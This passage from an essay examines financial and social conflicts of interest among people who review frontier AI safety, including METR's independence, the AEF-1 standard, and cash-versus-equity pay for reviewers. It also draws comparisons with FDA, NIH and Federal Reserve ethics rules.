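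Gyges thinks that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

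He wrote this before Anthropic published the new terms, which give METR more access and a right to publish but no power over a release. His point about friendships still applies. The experiments on self-serving judgment suggest that loyalty can bias people even when no money is involved.

### Fees, access and the next job

An outside reviewer can have more money at stake than an employee. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $3 million a year, 60% of it from one developer, and thinks a harsh report has a 10% chance of ending the contract. The expected cost is $180,000 in annual revenue (0.1 × 0.6 × $3 million), compared with $40,000 for the senior employee in the earlier example, who had $5 million of equity.

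METR avoids that problem by taking no fee, but it still needs access. AI companies have given it model access and free usage, which METR says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of what makes its work distinctive. A DMC member who hopes to serve on the company's next committee has a similar reason to be agreeable, but their career usually doesn't depend on the appointment.

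The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then receives a well-paid job offer from her while he is evaluating the company.

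The example is deliberately absurd, but the VIGOR chair's consulting contract might have fallen outside the FDA's advice against "ongoing" relationships in much the same way. A fixed waiting period before and after a review would cover both cases.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could refuse money from AI companies and still depend on a donor who owns shares in one. Anthropic's rule has the same gap, because a donor is not in anyone's reporting line. Such a donor may not influence the evaluation, and some donors presumably fund evaluations because they worry about AI. Disclosure would at least let readers check which donors hold stakes.

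*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes how the forum's members share funders, advisers and former employees with the AI industry. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. But Hedley also signed Not For Private Gain's statement criticising OpenAI's restructuring. A former job connects someone to a company but doesn't show that they favour it, and former employees may also know best where to look for problems.

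The main thing outsiders lack is knowledge. METR did not closely examine Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would give early warning of dangers in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy lets different reviewers take different sections, which helps fill gaps in expertise, but outsiders still lack what only a colleague would know, such as which tests the team considered and never ran.

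### Who should choose the outsiders

The FDA has warned that too strict a definition of independence would exclude the best-informed experts. Anthropic's rule, for example, excludes former employees who kept their shares, though they can now sell those shares on the stock market. A rule that also excluded everyone who had ever worked for an AI developer, or had friends at one, might leave very few people able to find the flaws in a safety report.

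Some critics of DMCs would keep the definition but have an independent public body choose the members instead of the drug company. Ellenberg thinks this may go too far, because it is hard to imagine one organisation finding the right experts for every trial in the industry.

She discusses two milder options, in which the company would still propose members but somebody else could reject them. One is to have the ethics committee vet the members. A trial at many hospitals may have many ethics committees, and she thinks it unrealistic to expect each one to check the members' finances, so this would work only if a single central committee oversaw the trial. The other is to have the FDA vet the members as it vets its own advisers. That would be simpler, but the agency would need considerably more resources.

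The objection about numbers is much weaker for AI. If six developers each needed four reviews a year, a public body would have to fill only 24 panels, and the same people could serve on several. Finding enough experts would be harder. The US government's AI center, the obvious candidate, has a small budget and has been losing staff. Checking the finances of people a developer has proposed would take less specialist knowledge than choosing them, so it seems a more realistic place to start.

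Congress could also have the government do the evaluating. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the evaluators were federal employees, section 208 would already stop them from working on matters that affected their own shares, their spouse's shares or a prospective employer, which would cover the job offer in Bak-Coleman's example.

Amodei published a second essay in November 2026, proposing legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Section 208 would not apply to private evaluators such as METR's staff, so a law that relied on them would need its own rule on their financial interests. Section 208's rule on prospective employers would be worth copying, since an evaluator who owns no shares today could accept a job at the company next month and receive a large grant of them. Anthropic has promised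 a more detailed proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

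## Paying reviewers without company equity

Outside evaluators can avoid owning a developer's shares, but they don't know everything an employee knows about how the tests went. A developer could instead keep its own staff on the review and pay them in cash, have them sell their shares, or restrict what they do with shares they keep.

### What the reviewer still stands to lose

The senior reviewer in the earlier example has $5 million of equity and would lose $200,000 if a delay cut the share price by 4%. The table shows how much of that loss remains under each option, ignoring tax.

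| Option | What the reviewer has afterwards | Personal loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $5 million of company shares | $200,000 |
| Cash of equal value in place of the shares | $5 million in cash | None |
| Sale and reinvestment in a broad fund | A fund with 2% of its money in the developer | $4,000 |
| Blind trust that still holds the shares | $5 million of company shares, run by a trustee | $200,000 |
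| Binding pledge to donate half | $2.5 million of shares to keep, $2.5 million to give away | $100,000 |
| Longer holding period | $5 million of shares that the reviewer can't sell yet | $200,000, or nothing if the price recovers in time |

Paying reviewers in cash removes their potential loss only if the cash also replaces the equity they already have. Someone who switches to an all-cash salary but keeps $5 million of old shares would still lose $200,000 if the share price fell 4%. Reviewers can't sell unvested shares, so the company would have to cancel those grants and promise a fixed sum that vests on the same dates. It should set the sum before the reviewer sees any test results. Otherwise, a reviewer who had read an alarming report could lock in a good price before investors heard the news. Replacing equity with cash also doesn't reduce a reviewer's fear of being dismissed.

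Shares are easier to sell once a company is publicly listed. US securities rules let employees sell under a plan they set up while they have no inside information, and most employees then have to wait at least 30 days before the first sale. A reviewer who moves the proceeds into a broad stock fund still has a small conflict, because AI companies make up a large part of the stock market. If alarming test results lowered the price of every AI-related company by 4%, and those companies made up 30% of the fund, a reviewer with $5 million in it would lose $60,000. Holding government bonds instead would avoid most of this conflict.

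Selling can also mean missing a large gain. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, reported that Anthropic offered in February to buy shares from current and former staff. When Anthropic listed in November, those shares were worth more than three times as much. If the company had forced a reviewer to sell $1 million of stock in February, the reviewer would have missed a gain of more than $2 million.

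In a blind trust, a trustee manages the owner's investments without telling the owner about the trades. This can work for a mixed portfolio, since after a while the owner no longer knows what is in it. It does little for a single block of shares, because the reviewer knows what went in. Under US federal ethics rules, the assets an official puts into a blind trust generally still count as a conflict until the trustee reports having sold them.

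A longer holding period leaves the reviewer's stake the same size but changes which events the reviewer cares about. Suppose a reviewer holds $5 million in shares, and a release carries a 5% chance of an accident two years later that would halve the share price. A reviewer who sells next month loses nothing, while one who has to wait three years loses $125,000 on average. The longer period therefore gives the reviewer a useful incentive to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but does little about harm that falls only on other people. It could also make a reviewer more reluctant to resign in protest if the company controlled when the restriction ended, as OpenAI's former staff found with tender offers.

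### Pledges and Anthropic's donation matching

A pledge only partly helps because donors usually care what happens to the money. If a reviewer has promised half of the shares to a charity that distributes malaria nets, a 4% fall in the share price means $100,000 less for nets, and a generous reviewer may mind that as much as losing the money personally. A more valuable gift may also save the reviewer some tax, so the reviewer can have a small personal interest even in the pledged half.

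Anthropic adds its own shares to employees' gifts. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of the staff take part. According to plan documents filed with the company's listing papers, Anthropic gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share from newer ones. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the matching shares are Class N stock, which generally carries no vote. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each.

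Other details are less well documented. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* quoted Anthropic's careers page as offering a one-to-one match on up to 25% of an employee's equity grant. In online forum comments, current and former employees describe an older three-to-one match on up to 50%. They say the company reduced the offer for people who joined after about May or June 2024 and kept the old terms for everyone else. The filed documents support the two matching rates, but the 50% limit and the 2024 date come largely from these comments. Another online account dates the change to 2025.

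The match can make an altruistic reviewer's conflict larger. Under the older terms, the reviewer with $5 million would pledge $2.5 million and the company would add $7.5 million. A 4% fall would then cost the reviewer $100,000 personally and the charities $400,000. A reviewer who valued the donations as much as their own money would have $500,000 at stake, compared with $200,000 if they had pledged nothing. Under the newer terms, they would pledge $1.25 million and have $250,000 at stake.

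Once a charity has sold donated shares, the gift no longer depends on the share price, so donating early would help a lot. But employees often can't choose when to donate. Canelakes reported that most holders of Anthropic stock can't sell during a lock-up of up to 180 days after the listing. Many also can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027. OpenAI's staff also had to wait for permission to donate, and a source told The Verge that the company kept its promise to let them about 18 months late.

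Anthropic's own giving will also grow with the company's value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a charitable fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offering price of $83, which would put the next addition near $124.50. At that price, the addition would be worth roughly $42 billion. A reviewer who owned no shares but wanted the fund to help people who lose their jobs to AI would still have a reason to want the price to reach that level.

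Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund AI safety work among other causes, were early investors in Anthropic. AsiaOne reported that they moved their stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. The transfer addresses their personal gain, but as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, how much it can give depends partly on Anthropic's success.

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is weaker than a binding one because the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable, as *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, worth an average of roughly $20 billion per founder at the offering price. After giving away 80%, an average founder would still have $4 billion and would lose $160 million if the share price fell 4%. Founders can give away up to 98% of their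 ordinary shares without losing their say over the special share that controls most shareholder votes.

### Four pay policies

In a footnote to his exchange about equity, Carlsmith listed several policies that a company or the wider AI safety community could adopt. He was unsure which would be best.

The most drastic option is to give nobody at the company equity and pay everyone in cash. Unlike the others, it would cover the senior leaders, who own the most and have the most influence. It would also treat safety staff and everyone else alike. But if Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees received an average of $1.5 million of equity a year, the figure reported for OpenAI, replacing it with cash would cost about $8 billion a year. Anthropic had sales of $17.0 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so it might be able to afford this, but a young company couldn't. A developer that acted alone would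 probably also lose staff to competitors that still offered shares, so the policy would work better if all the developers adopted it together.

Paying only safety staff in cash, at the same overall level as their colleagues, is much cheaper. For 100 reviewers, it would cost about $150 million a year on the same assumption. It removes the equity stake of the people who run and interpret the tests, and outsiders could easily understand the arrangement.

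It is hard to decide what "the same level" means. If the company had paid reviewers cash to match the value of its shares in February 2026, their colleagues' equity would have more than tripled in value by November. The reviewers would have been better off if the shares had crashed, but few people join a fast-growing company expecting that, so the company might have to pay a premium to recruit them. It would also have to decide who counts as safety staff, and what to do about an engineer who already holds $3 million of stock and moves from training models to testing them.

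Reviewers paid in cash could no longer tell colleagues that they too would lose money from a delay, but that drawback seems minor compared with the benefit of conclusions that outsiders can trust more.

A company could pay reviewers entirely in cash and still let them vote as shareholders by giving them stock that carries no right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a plan to issue employees a special class of stock of this kind, which would let them vote on certain limited matters.

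The third policy is to pay safety staff substantially less than other staff. Its supporters could argue that lower pay attracts people who care about the work. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, which suggests that the company worries about their motives. But Carlsmith pointed out that lower pay would make safety roles less attractive than work on making models more capable. He thought that many strong researchers care about both safety and money, and that their number was growing. Lower pay would also leave reviewers with less savings, making it harder for them to risk their jobs. Replacing the shares with cash of equal value would remove the equity without these drawbacks.

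The last option is informal pressure on individual safety employees to refuse equity or take a large pay cut. This costs the company nothing and needs nobody's approval, but it works best on the most conscientious people. Their less scrupulous colleagues keep their shares and may gain more influence, because they can afford to stay longer. Carlsmith noted that the same expectation could apply to all of a company's staff, which would at least be fairer to the safety teams.

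Giving up equity can make a warning more credible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising, as some people do with warnings about AI. But Coxon gave up his equity by leaving, so Anthropic also lost a critic on its staff. Under a cash-pay policy, someone in his position could stay in the job without losing that credibility.

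All four policies could reduce donations. Carlsmith guessed that many people who share his approach to charity should be glad on balance that Anthropic's staff had accepted equity, depending on how much the staff give and to what. This is a good argument against ending equity for everyone, but a weaker one against ending it for reviewers. If 100 of Anthropic's employees had pledged an average amount, their pledges and the company's matching shares would be worth about $1.4 billion, less than 2% of the total. The reviewers could also donate some of their cash, and the company could match it.

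### Rules for US officials

Governments have long restricted what their staff may own. US federal employees can usually keep a conflicting investment if they stay out of the matters it affects. But an agency can order an employee to sell if staying out would take them away from work central to their job, and the employee normally has up to 90 days to do so. An AI reviewer who owns the developer's shares would be in that position, because staying out would mean not doing the review.

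The FDA generally forbids its employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies that do a significant part of their business in FDA-regulated products. Employees who don't have to file financial disclosure forms may have small holdings. The rule doesn't cover the part-time experts on the FDA's advisory committees. The FDA is stricter with its own reviewers than with members of data monitoring committees, for whom it only makes recommendations.

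An official forced to sell $5 million of shares that had cost almost nothing could owe about $1.2 million in federal tax. Congress lets officials postpone this tax if the Office of Government Ethics first certifies that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. The official then has 60 days to put the money into US government securities or an approved diversified fund, and pays the tax only on selling the new investment. Henry Paulson sold roughly $500 million of Goldman Sachs stock under this arrangement when he became Treasury secretary in 2006.

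Neither a private company's reviewers nor part-time government advisers can use the tax deferral. Congress could extend it to AI reviewers, though some voters would presumably object to a tax break for millionaires at AI companies. A developer could pay the reviewers' tax, but that payment would be taxable too.

In 2005, the National Institutes of Health announced rules that would have made thousands of employees sell their drug and biotechnology shares. Staff objected that this would make it harder to recruit and keep scientists, and the final version required only a small group of senior officials to sell. This suggests that an AI developer should start by requiring sales from the few people with the most influence over a release, and tell recruits about the requirement before they accept the job.

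### The Federal Reserve's 2022 rules

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tightened its investment rules after an outcry over trades that two of its regional bank presidents made in 2020. The new policy, which its interest-rate committee adopted in February 2022, covers the committee's members, the other senior officials of the regional banks, and senior staff who work closely with the committee, as well as their spouses and minor children.

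These people may not buy individual shares or funds that focus on a single industry, or hold individual bonds or cryptocurrencies, among other assets. For other investments, they generally have to give 45 days' notice that they can't withdraw, get approval, and keep what they buy for at least a year. They may not trade at all during periods of severe stress in financial markets.

The notice period would be useful even at a developer that let reviewers keep their shares. Lena Marsh, the invented reviewer in the specimen disclosure, planned to sell $400,000 of stock five weeks after a release decision. Under a 45-day rule, she would have had to commit to the sale before that decision. She couldn't have cancelled it after seeing good test results, but a delay to the release could still have lowered the price she got.

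Little evidence shows whether the rules have changed anyone's judgment about interest rates, and such an effect would be as hard to show as it was for the VIGOR board. The rules have not prevented every forbidden trade. In 2024, Adriana Kugler, then a Federal Reserve governor, disclosed that her spouse had bought individual shares without her knowledge, in breach of the policy. The case is a reason to combine a ban with disclosure that covers the whole household, because without that disclosure the purchases might never have become public.

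### Whether anyone in AI has such a rule

As of December 2026, no frontier AI developer appears to have published a rule barring its own staff reviewers from holding its equity. Anthropic comes closest, but its limits cover only people it doesn't employ. Some developers may have private arrangements with individual employees.

Government evaluators work under general rules that predate frontier AI. Section 208 covers staff at the US center. British civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute, must stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. Neither body appears to have announced a separate ban on owning AI companies' shares.

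Anthropic couldn't easily make most of its reviewers sell their equity before their lock-ups end in 2027. It could replace their unvested grants with fixed cash sums sooner, and offer new reviewers cash from their first day.
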